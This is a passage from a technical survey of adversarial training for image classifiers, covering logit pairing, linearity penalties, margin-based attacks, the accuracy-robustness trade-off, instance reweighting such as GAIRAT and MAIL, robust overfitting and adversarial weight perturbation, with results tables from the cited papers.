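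In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 reduced its accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

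Engstrom and colleagues point to several causes. The training attack was targeted, so it lowered the loss for a random wrong class instead of looking for the worst perturbation. The objective also included a loss on clean images, unlike the min-max objective. The clean loss can't explain much by itself, since TRADES has one too and has proved far more robust. The strongest evidence is the loss around the images, which was sometimes lower close to the image and bumpier than in an ordinary network. This gradient masking meant that gradient attacks needed more steps to succeed, so a ten-step test stopped too early.

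A network can also cut the squared distance to a quarter, without changing any decision, by halving all its logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) therefore treats pairing as partly a way to limit the size of the logits. Kannan and colleagues had seen hints of this. Pairing random clean images, often from different classes, seemed to make networks robust on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and so did penalising large logits. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that these two variants only made the attacker's search harder. Adversarial pairing did seem to give some robustness, especially together with adversarial training, but much less than originally claimed.

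### Penalising curvature and slope

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) tries to make the loss surface easier to search, the opposite of what happened with logit pairing. Its penalty, local linearity regularisation, uses the largest error of the linear approximation inside the ball:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|

where g is again the gradient of the loss at the clean image. For every allowed δ, it follows that

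|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ(ε, x)

If both terms on the right of the inequality are small, no perturbation can change the loss much. Training searches for the δ at which the linear approximation is least accurate, then penalises both γ and |g·δ| there. GradAlign keeps the direction of the gradient steady but doesn't limit its size, so the loss can still be steep even if it is perfectly linear. The inequality would guarantee a limit on the change in loss if γ could be computed exactly, but the gradient search used to estimate γ may miss the maximum, as PGD may.

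Results with the linearity penalty vary widely. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports 22.05% accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 43.51% with PGD training, although the penalty gave clean accuracy eight points higher. The paper did not tune any method for its best score. The original work's model, which uses a larger network, has about 53% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench. There is better evidence that robust models tend to be more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, on 10,000 ImageNet images, robust models had linearity errors about a hundred times smaller than an ordinary model's. PGD training produces this linearity without an explicit penalty, so the penalty is mainly useful for reducing the number of attack steps.

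### Is cross-entropy the wrong objective for the attacker?

All these methods use a smooth loss in place of classification error. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is sound when the defender minimizes the loss but not when the attacker maximizes it. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on classification error, so lowering it to near zero forces the error down, but an attacker can raise it without causing any error.

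In their ten-class example, one perturbation makes the network assign probability 0.11 to the correct class, 0.09 to one wrong class and 0.10 to each of the other eight. Another makes it assign 0.49 to the correct class and 0.51 to a single wrong class. The cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it picks the first perturbation, although only the second causes a misclassification.

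They propose that the attacker maximise the margin, the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one. A positive margin means a misclassification, and if the largest margin in the ball is negative, no adversarial example exists. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, run a gradient search for the perturbation that gives that class the largest margin.
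2. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin over all wrong classes.
3. In training, update the weights to lower the ordinary cross-entropy on that perturbed image.

The game is "non-zero-sum" because the attacker and the defender now optimise different quantities. BETA runs a separate search for each wrong class. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes, so ten steps of BETA take about 90 forward-backward passes, nine times as many as ten-step PGD. ImageNet would require 999 searches per image.

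Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models at 8/255 and tested each with several attacks. The robust scores below are the lowest under any of them, for the best checkpoint on held-out data and for the last one:

| Training | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
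| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

MART also gives more weight to misclassified images. With early stopping, BETA training gives at most two points more robust accuracy than the other methods. Its advantage is clear at the end of training, when the PGD model has lost four points and the BETA models almost none. This is good evidence that the choice of attack loss affects robust overfitting, but it comes from one network on one dataset. Early stopping gives most of this benefit with much less computation.

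When used to test nine leading CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack. But AutoAttack's own targeted component did as well or slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps. That component already uses a loss based on differences between logits, so using the margin for testing was not new.

The usual objective does provide some guarantee. Zhang and colleagues point out that the maximum cross-entropy over the ball is an upper bound on robust error, so driving the true maximum close to zero would remove the robust error too. The bound is loose when the loss is high, as it is on CIFAR-10. The cross-entropy attacker is also reasonably effective in practice, since AutoAttack lowered the original PGD-trained model's score by only three points.

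Robey and colleagues derived their objective by hand, whereas *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can invent better machine-learning methods. Its 140 tasks include robust training. An agent may edit only the component under study, and the number of epochs and the batch size stay within fixed limits, so it can't win by training for longer. Each task has at least three human methods to beat and at least three test settings. The agents, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were far from reliably beating the best human methods, and were better at tuning methods than at inventing them. These results pool all twelve research areas, and stronger models have come out since.

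### Whether clean accuracy must fall

TRADES has a parameter that sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy, because raising one seems to lower the other in trained networks. Researchers disagree about whether this trade-off comes from the data or from the training methods.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Another d features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, for example 3/√d. Each of these is nearly useless alone, but their average has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d, so its sign matches y more than 99% of the time.

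An l_infinity attacker with a radius of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature to −ηy, which is its mean for the other class. With d = 10,000, this takes a change of 0.06 per feature. The attacker can't reverse the first feature, because that would take a change of more than 1.

Without an attack, an input whose first feature points to +1 while its weak features point to −1 is almost certainly a −1 example with a wrong first feature, which describes 5% of −1 examples. Under attack, it is usually a +1 example with altered weak features, and 95% of +1 examples turn into such inputs. The classifier has to give the same answer in both cases, so answering +1 adds at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean error. In general, if the first feature is right with probability P, a classifier with clean error e has a robust accuracy of at most eP/(1 − P). Here, a classifier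 with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, while one that uses only the first feature has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

The proof holds with unlimited data and for every classifier, so better training can't remove the conflict in this problem. But it doesn't show that photographs have the same structure. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) also objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, since it moves the weak features to where the other class's features normally lie. Zhang and colleagues' example has a similar limit. They divide a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels, so every point is within ε of the other class. The perfect classifier has 100% robust error, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has 50%.

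Yang and colleagues checked whether real images lie that close together. They measured the l_infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label:

| Dataset | Twice the usual radius (2ε) | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
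| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" finds that images from different classes are more than 2ε apart in each dataset it measures, where ε is the standard attack radius for that dataset. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet with fewer classes), this holds after a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed. The paper then proves that if all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the image's own class is still at least as near as any other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the standard radius.

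This refutes the idea that the benchmark images force a trade-off at the usual radii. It doesn't rule out a forced trade-off over the full distribution of photographs, because Yang and colleagues, as they acknowledge, measured only samples. The theorem doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' problem, because the normal distributions in it overlap. Also, a single very different pixel value is enough to make the l_infinity distance between two images large.

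The theorem also does not show how to learn the classifier, which can be constructed only if the location of every possible member of each class is known. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this objection with a family of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn. It warns that this does not imply that the robust classifier can be learned from data.

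Yang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to poor generalisation. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84% clean accuracy on the training set but 83.51% on the test set. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Ordinary training still gave 93.8% clean accuracy, nine points more than TRADES with dropout, so dropout narrows the trade-off in practice but doesn't remove it.

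### Limited data as the cause

Limited data can cause a trade-off even when the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* with a function shaped like a staircase. Most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Perturbations move an input slightly without changing the correct output. With 40 examples, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is right at every whole number. Robust training has to fit a flat step around each example, and the resulting curve does badly between them. With 25,000 examples, the data cover every step, and robust training does better than ordinary training. The training problem is convex, so the trade-off can't be caused by a failure to find the minimum.

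Their next paper, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), shows how adding a correct training example can increase test error. Suppose the true weights of a linear model are (1, 0, 1), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Among all the weights that fit, training picks the shortest vector, (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first weight. Adding the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1, changes the shortest solution to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. The average test error rises if the variance of the inputs along the second direction is more than three times their variance along the first.

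Raghunathan and colleagues study robust self-training as a remedy. The trainer trains an ordinary model, uses it to label a large set of unlabeled images, and then trains a robust model on both the original and the newly labeled images. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabeled data, they prove that this never increases clean error and makes robust error equal to clean error. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

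The evidence is mixed on how the amount of labeled data changes adversarial training's effect on clean accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the subsets grew, and they extrapolated that it would eventually close. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, and hurt it when they were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such harm on MNIST and attributed the difference to how they initialised the network.

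With 500,000 unlabeled images, self-training raised the clean accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. With TRADES, clean accuracy rose from 84.0% to 89.7% and robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%. Because more data improved both at once, the earlier models can't have been at the limit of any fixed trade-off in the data. But ordinary training with the same unlabeled images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, 4.6 points higher than PGD training.

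## Adjusting the attack or the weight for each example

Standard PGD training uses the same radius, number of attack steps and loss weight for every image. Suppose the radius is 8/255 and each PGD step is 2/255. Along the attack's path, image A lies 3/255 from the decision boundary and image B lies 20/255 from it. The attack on A crosses the boundary at the second step and ends 5/255 beyond it, possibly among clean images of another class. The network then has to bend its boundary around A, which can lower clean accuracy. The attack on B never reaches the boundary, so the network still classifies B correctly and learns little from it.

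Some researchers weaken the attack on images like A so that the network can fit them, while others give these images more weight because they are the ones a real attacker would exploit.

### Curricula

A curriculum starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) measure difficulty by the number of PGD steps. Training begins on clean images. When validation accuracy against all attacks up to the current strength has not improved for ten epochs, they restore the best weights and add a step to the attack, up to seven on CIFAR-10.

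The network tends to forget the weaker attacks as it moves on. On SVHN, accuracy under six-step PGD was close to 100% after the seven-step stage and below 10% during the nine-step stage. Cai and colleagues therefore mix attacks of every strength so far into each batch. They also round each pixel value to four bits before the trained network sees it. They report an increase in robust accuracy from 46.18% to 69.27% on CIFAR-10, counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack on a list that includes 100-step PGD. Their own ablation on the same network shows where the gain comes from:

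| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Mixed batches only | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum only | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 1.20% | 69.27% |

Without rounding, every version of the curriculum does worse than plain PGD training. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so it can stop a gradient attack without making the network robust. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that others had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence. The 69.27% is therefore weak evidence for the curriculum.

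Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, object that the number of steps is a poor measure of strength, because extra steps can overshoot. They propose the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much the attacker could still gain if the loss were linear. Let x₀ be the clean image, x_k the attacked image after k steps, and g the gradient of the loss at x_k. For an l_infinity ball,

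c(x_k) = max over allowed x of (x − x_k)·g = ε‖g‖₁ − (x_k − x₀)·g

With g = (3, −4, 0), a perturbation can gain at most 7ε. If the attack has found (ε, 0, 0), it has gained 3ε, so c = 4ε, the amount the second pixel could still add. At (ε, −ε, 0), c is zero. A value of zero means that following the gradient gives no further improvement, but the point may not be the global maximum. A masked gradient would also give a value near zero.

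On CIFAR-10, attacked images with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy. PGD reached low values easily early in training and less easily later. When Wang, Ma and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, the final network was more robust. Their dynamic training makes this gradual. In epoch t, PGD stops on each image once its FOSC falls to

c_t = max(c_max − t × c_max/T′, 0)

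They set c_max to 0.5 and T′ to 100 out of 120 epochs, so the last 20 epochs use the strongest attacks. With the wide network from Mądry and colleagues, they compared three methods:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum by step count | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Dynamic (FOSC) | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack compares the scores of the correct class and the strongest wrong class instead of maximising cross-entropy. Under this attack, dynamic training's lead shrinks from 2.9 points to 0.5, and the step-count curriculum does worse than plain PGD training. RobustBench has no AutoAttack score for either curriculum. Wang, Ma and colleagues also prove that dynamic training converges. Their proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave inside each ball, which would give it only one maximum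 there, but Mądry and colleagues found many.

### Friendly adversarial training

Friendly adversarial training weakens the attack only on images where the attack succeeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, train on the perturbed image with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by at least a small margin. If the attack finds no misclassified image, they train on the perturbed image with the highest loss, as in PGD training.

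Zhang, Xu and colleagues run PGD for up to K steps. Once the network misclassifies the image, PGD takes up to τ more steps and stops. With τ = 0, the attack on image A stops at 4/255, just past the boundary, while the attack on B runs to the end. With τ = K, the method is ordinary PGD training. They recommend a τ between 0 and 3, since larger values lowered clean accuracy without adding much robustness. Stopping the attack early also creates a curriculum without a preset schedule, because PGD needs more steps to fool the network as it becomes more robust.

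They reported 89.34% clean accuracy and 46.13% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 2.0 and 0.3 points more than Mądry and colleagues' model. Training at 16/255 raised accuracy under PGD to 49.86% and lowered clean accuracy to 87.00%. They concluded from these results that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy.

Under AutoAttack, friendly training looks more like another way to choose a point on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, compared several methods on the same data and networks. On a wide residual network, friendly training had 89.70% clean accuracy and 47.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.80% and 48.46% for PGD training. On a ResNet-18, it gained 3.1 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point of robust accuracy.

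RobustBench lists a friendly-trained model with 53.51% robust accuracy and 84.52% clean accuracy. It probably uses the TRADES loss, since its clean accuracy is close to what Zhang, Xu and colleagues report for that version. The original TRADES model, with the same architecture and no extra data, has 53.08% robust accuracy at a very slightly smaller radius. The 0.4-point gain could come from differences between training runs.

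### A separate radius for each image

Instance-adaptive adversarial training, as Bai and colleagues describe it, gives each image the largest radius at which the whole ball still belongs to one class. An image near the class boundary therefore gets a smaller ball than one far from it. This improves clean accuracy but slightly reduces robustness, as one would expect if the images nearest the boundary get the least protection. The survey lists an accuracy of 59.28% for the method on ImageNet under 1,000-step PGD. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has no entry for it.

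Customized adversarial training also softens the labels according to the radius. Its reported 73.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD is suspect because it nearly equals the AutoAttack score of RobustBench's top entry, which used a much larger network and 300 million generated images.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) tries to increase each image's distance from the boundary directly. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin d(x) as the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error, and they minimise

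sum over correctly classified images of max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β × sum over misclassified images of L(x)

An image stops contributing once its margin reaches d_max. The difficulty is that d(x) depends on the network's weights in a complicated way. Ding and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, its gradient is proportional to the gradient of a classification loss at the shortest successful perturbation. Lowering the loss at that point pushes the boundary outward. Each update therefore works as follows:

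1. Run PGD at an initial radius to find a promising direction.
2. Search along that direction, by repeated halving, for the point where the prediction changes.
3. If the margin is below d_max, lower the cross-entropy at that point. If the network already misclassifies the clean image, train on the clean image instead.

The same analysis shows that PGD training with a fixed radius ε raises a lower bound on an image's margin when ε is smaller than that margin. When ε is larger, the training raises an upper bound, which may not change the margin itself. In the opening example, a fixed radius of 8/255 is too large for A and too small for B.

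Ding and colleagues report that MMA matches the best fixed-radius models without careful tuning of ε and does better on average over a range of radii. It does less well at 8/255 alone, where RobustBench lists it at 41.44% on CIFAR-10, below the original PGD model's 44.04%. However, the MMA network is much narrower, and the list has no baseline with the same architecture. The objective may also contribute to the gap, because a larger average margin doesn't guarantee more robust images at a given radius. Two images with margins of 4/255 and 16/255 have a higher average than two with margins of 9/255, but only one image in the first pair withstands an attack at 8/255, while both in the second do.

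### Weighting the loss

A trainer can also keep the attack fixed and change how much each image counts. MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training) starts from the observation that TRADES pulls the clean and attacked outputs together even when the clean output is wrong. It multiplies this stability term by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the correct label on the clean image. An image with p_y = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with p_y = 0.2 gets 0.8. Bai and colleagues list MART's reported accuracy as 55.45% under 20-step PGD with a ResNet-18.

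*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduces GAIRAT, which puts the weight on the whole adversarial loss. It argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so they should concentrate on images near the boundary. The size of the loss is a poor guide to which images those are, because adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses. GAIRAT instead counts κ, the number of PGD steps for which the network still classifies the image correctly, and sets

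w = [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]/2

The trainer then rescales the weights so that they average 1 in each batch. With K = 10 and λ = 0, an image that withstands three attack steps gets a weight of 0.98 before rescaling, and one that withstands seven gets 0.02. Training starts with ordinary PGD and applies the weights only later, because the early decision boundary is not very informative. On a wide residual network, the reported accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 51.96% to 57.81%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

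Wang, Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison gives a very different picture once AutoAttack replaces PGD:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | PGD, 100 steps, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% | 48.46% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% | 53.40% |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 48.40% | 51.40% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% | 40.30% |
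| MAIL with PGD loss | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% | 47.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES loss | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% | 53.90% |

GAIRAT is 5.9 points more accurate than PGD training under the PGD attack but 11.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger deficit on a ResNet-18, with 32.57% for GAIRAT and 48.57% for PGD training. MART is clearly better than PGD training but not consistently better than TRADES.

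With extra training data, GAIRAT's deficit disappears. RobustBench lists GAIRAT at 59.64%, MART at 56.29%, and Carmon and colleagues' 2019 self-training model, which has the same architecture and also used extra data, at 59.53%. MART is therefore 3.2 points behind the self-training model. GAIRAT is 0.1 points ahead of it, but this is not evidence of a gain, particularly since GAIRAT's score is for a radius of about 7.9/255 instead of 8/255.

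### How reweighting can raise only the PGD score

GAIRAT uses PGD to set its weights, so the images most vulnerable to PGD get the largest weights. Gao and colleagues found that about four-fifths of the training images got weights below 0.2. They also found that many of the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD were not among the 10,000 most vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack. GAIRAT can therefore give a low weight to an image that resists PGD but is vulnerable to another attack.

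The step count is also unreliable for PGD itself. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe an image on which PGD stalled after 14 steps and still had not succeeded after 50, so GAIRAT would have treated the image as safe. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size succeeded at step 15.

Reweighting can also mask the network's gradients. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the network's logits by 10 when computing the attack. This doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it changes the gradient of the cross-entropy. GAIRAT's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack against a PGD-trained model, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's drop to gradient masking, and note that running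 PGD for 200 steps hardly exposed it.

Scaling the logits may help because it focuses the attack on the wrong class that is easiest to reach. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 0.5, the nearest wrong class has 0.4, and the other eight classes have 0. The cross-entropy attack pushes up all nine wrong logits, and only 16% of that push goes to the nearest class. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises this share to 87%. If GAIRAT's tiny weights do little to make the network separate its logits, ordinary PGD would direct much of its push at classes that are harder to reach. AutoAttack avoids this problem because it includes a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

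Better weights recover most of the lost robustness. MAIL, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, bases each example's weight not on the step count but on the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class, both measured on the attacked image. Under AutoAttack, MAIL still scores slightly below unweighted training with the PGD loss, but with the TRADES loss it gains 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and 0.5 on the wide network. One likely reason is that with TRADES, MAIL weights only the stability term, so every clean image keeps its full influence.

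The results for step-count weights fit this explanation. In the ResNet-18 experiments, these weights lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 9 to 12 points for PGD training, but by only 3.7 for TRADES and 2.4 for MART. Gao and colleagues guarantee each image a minimum total weight by adding clean loss when the adversarial weight is low. This brought AutoAttack accuracy back to 48.60%, level with the 48.57% of unweighted training. Reweighting therefore has some support as an addition to TRADES, but none of these results suggests that it improves plain PGD training.

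### Unequal robustness between classes

Robustness can also differ between classes, which Zhao and colleagues call a fairness problem. Testers measure it by computing clean and robust accuracy for each class, using the same attack and radius throughout. They report the lowest class score and the gap between the best and worst classes alongside the average, which can hide a large gap. If nine classes had 55% robust accuracy and the tenth had 15%, the average would be 51%. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so a class score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a small improvement in the worst class may be noise.

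The remedies apply the same tools to classes instead of single images. A trainer can raise the loss weight of a weak class, but if the average weight stays at 1, doubling the weight of one class in ten cuts every other class's weight by a ninth. Average robust accuracy then falls unless the weak class gains at least nine points for each point the other classes lose on average. Enlarging the weak class's radius pushes the boundary towards neighbouring classes and may reduce their clean accuracy. Shrinking the radius makes the class easier to fit but gives up protection near the edge of the original ball. As with GAIRAT, a gain under the training attack is not enough to show robustness, so the tester needs AutoAttack scores for each class.

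## Robust overfitting and how to prevent it

A network trained with any of these losses and weights can still lose robustness if training goes on too long. In ordinary training, people usually train for as long as they can, since test accuracy rarely falls. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on the test set can fall as training continues.

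They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a wide residual network. Training lasted 200 epochs, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and fell by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first drop, accuracy under ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8%. Then it declined, and by the end it was 48.6%. Clean accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%. Rice and colleagues named the decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

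| Dataset | l_infinity radius | Best robust accuracy | Average of last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures come from further training of a published model, and they varied widely from epoch to epoch. Under l_2 attacks, the losses on the three smaller datasets ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 points.

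Robust overfitting does not seem to require a sudden drop in the learning rate. Smoother schedules overfitted too, and their best checkpoints were worse. On SVHN, where training started at a learning rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to decline before the rate was lowered. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy throughout training but still lost much of it by the end.

Rice and colleagues then compared early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint that does best on held-out images, with other remedies on a ResNet-18. They tuned the strength of each:

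| Remedy | Best checkpoint on test images | Checkpoint used |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| l_1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| l_2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanks out a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra unlabeled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The last column shows the checkpoint chosen on held-out data for early stopping and the final checkpoint for the other methods. Apart from extra data, no remedy had a noticeably better best checkpoint than plain PGD training, and none beat early stopping when training ran to the end. The penalties were either too weak to prevent the decline or so strong that the network learned less.

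### Recognising the pattern

Robust overfitting shows up as robust accuracy that rises on training images but falls on held-out images under the same attack. The difference between the two accuracies is the robust generalisation gap, which *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) measures with ten-step PGD. In a CIFAR-10 run from *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a ResNet-18 reached its best test robustness at epoch 103, when it withstood PGD on about 60% of the training images. By epoch 200, it withstood PGD on 84% of the training images but only 43% of the test images. Clean accuracy and training loss don't reveal the problem, since both usually keep improving.

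Running multi-step PGD on some training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. If accuracy has collapsed on the training images as well as the test images, the network has catastrophically overfitted to a weak attack. If training accuracy is still rising, the problem is robust overfitting. Robust overfitting can also occur in single-step training without the collapse. When Rice and colleagues cut the FGSM step size to 7/255, robust accuracy fell gradually from 46.3% to 40.2%.

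### How many examples robustness needs

One possible reason for the gap is that a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ* + σz

Here θ* is an unknown list of d numbers with a typical size of 1, z is standard normal noise, and σ is a small constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, a single coordinate reveals little about the class, but all d together reveal it almost perfectly.

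A simple learner averages y × x over n training examples to get an estimate w of θ*, then classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. On clean inputs, one example is enough for 99% accuracy. An l_infinity attacker can shift w·x by ε‖w‖₁, so noise in the estimate now matters. Each entry of w contains noise of about σ/√n, which gives the attacker roughly ε × d × σ/√n over all d entries. The correct class leads by about d on average. The lead survives only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, for radii that are neither tiny nor larger than 1/4, the number of examples needed satisfies

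c × ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c′ × ε²√d

where c and c′ are constants. The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm. An attacker who has seen the training data can compute the best available estimate of θ* and subtract it from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other, after which the two classes look identical. With too few examples, this estimate is small enough to fit inside the ball. Ignoring the logarithm, going from the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the 150,528 of an ImageNet image would multiply the examples needed by seven, while ordinary classification would still need only one.

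The result depends heavily on the data. If every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, a classifier can undo any perturbation smaller than 1 by rounding each value, and one example is enough again. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a fixed thresholding layer reduced the number of examples that robust training needed on them. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

The theorem doesn't explain why a network gets worse as training continues. Rice and colleagues' best and final CIFAR-10 checkpoints were trained on the same images but differ by eight points, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that real images may be less noisy than those in their model, and that a network's architecture can provide knowledge that the simple learner lacks. Data still matters in practice, since Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) found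 in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that adding 500,000 images with predicted labels eliminated the decline.

### Adversarial weight perturbation

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* connects the gap to how sharply the adversarial loss rises when the weights change. In its experiments, this loss surface was flat until the best checkpoint and grew steeper as the gap widened. The method it proposes, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network to keep its loss low even after a harmful change v to the weights:

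minimise over θ the maximum over v of the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

The limit on v is relative, ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖ for each layer l, with γ often 0.005. A fixed limit would make little sense, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave the network's output unchanged. Each update has four steps:

1. Attack every image in the batch with ten-step PGD.
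2. Take one step on the weights in the direction that most raises the loss on the attacked batch. This gives a single v for the whole batch.
3. Compute the weight gradient at θ + v.
4. Remove v and apply that gradient to the original weights.

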